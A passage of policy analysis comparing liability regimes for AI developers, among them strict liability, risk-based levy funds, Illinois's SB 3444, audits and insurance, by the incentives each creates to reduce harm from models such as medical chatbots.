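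Strict liability and a fund with risk-based levies create the best incentives because a company lowers what it pays mainly by causing less harm. Illinois's SB 3444 creates the worst, since a careless developer could have qualified for its protection without making anything safer. Audits and insurance fall in between, and their incentives could be better or worse depending on the details. For example, an auditor who asks a medical chatbot 100,000 questions and counts the dangerous doses gives its developer a reason to fix the model. Checking only that the developer has a testing policy would just encourage it to write a policy.

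The test leaves out the main weaknesses of strict liability, which are withdrawal and companies that can't pay. Required insurance could cover part of what those companies owe, but only if insurers are willing to sell it. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) therefore calls for more research on combining different approaches to liability for AI agents. One such combination would be strict liability for harm to bystanders, backed by insurance priced on tested performance. People who use free medical advice would still depend on a negligence rule and on jurors who can tell a careful developer from a careless one.
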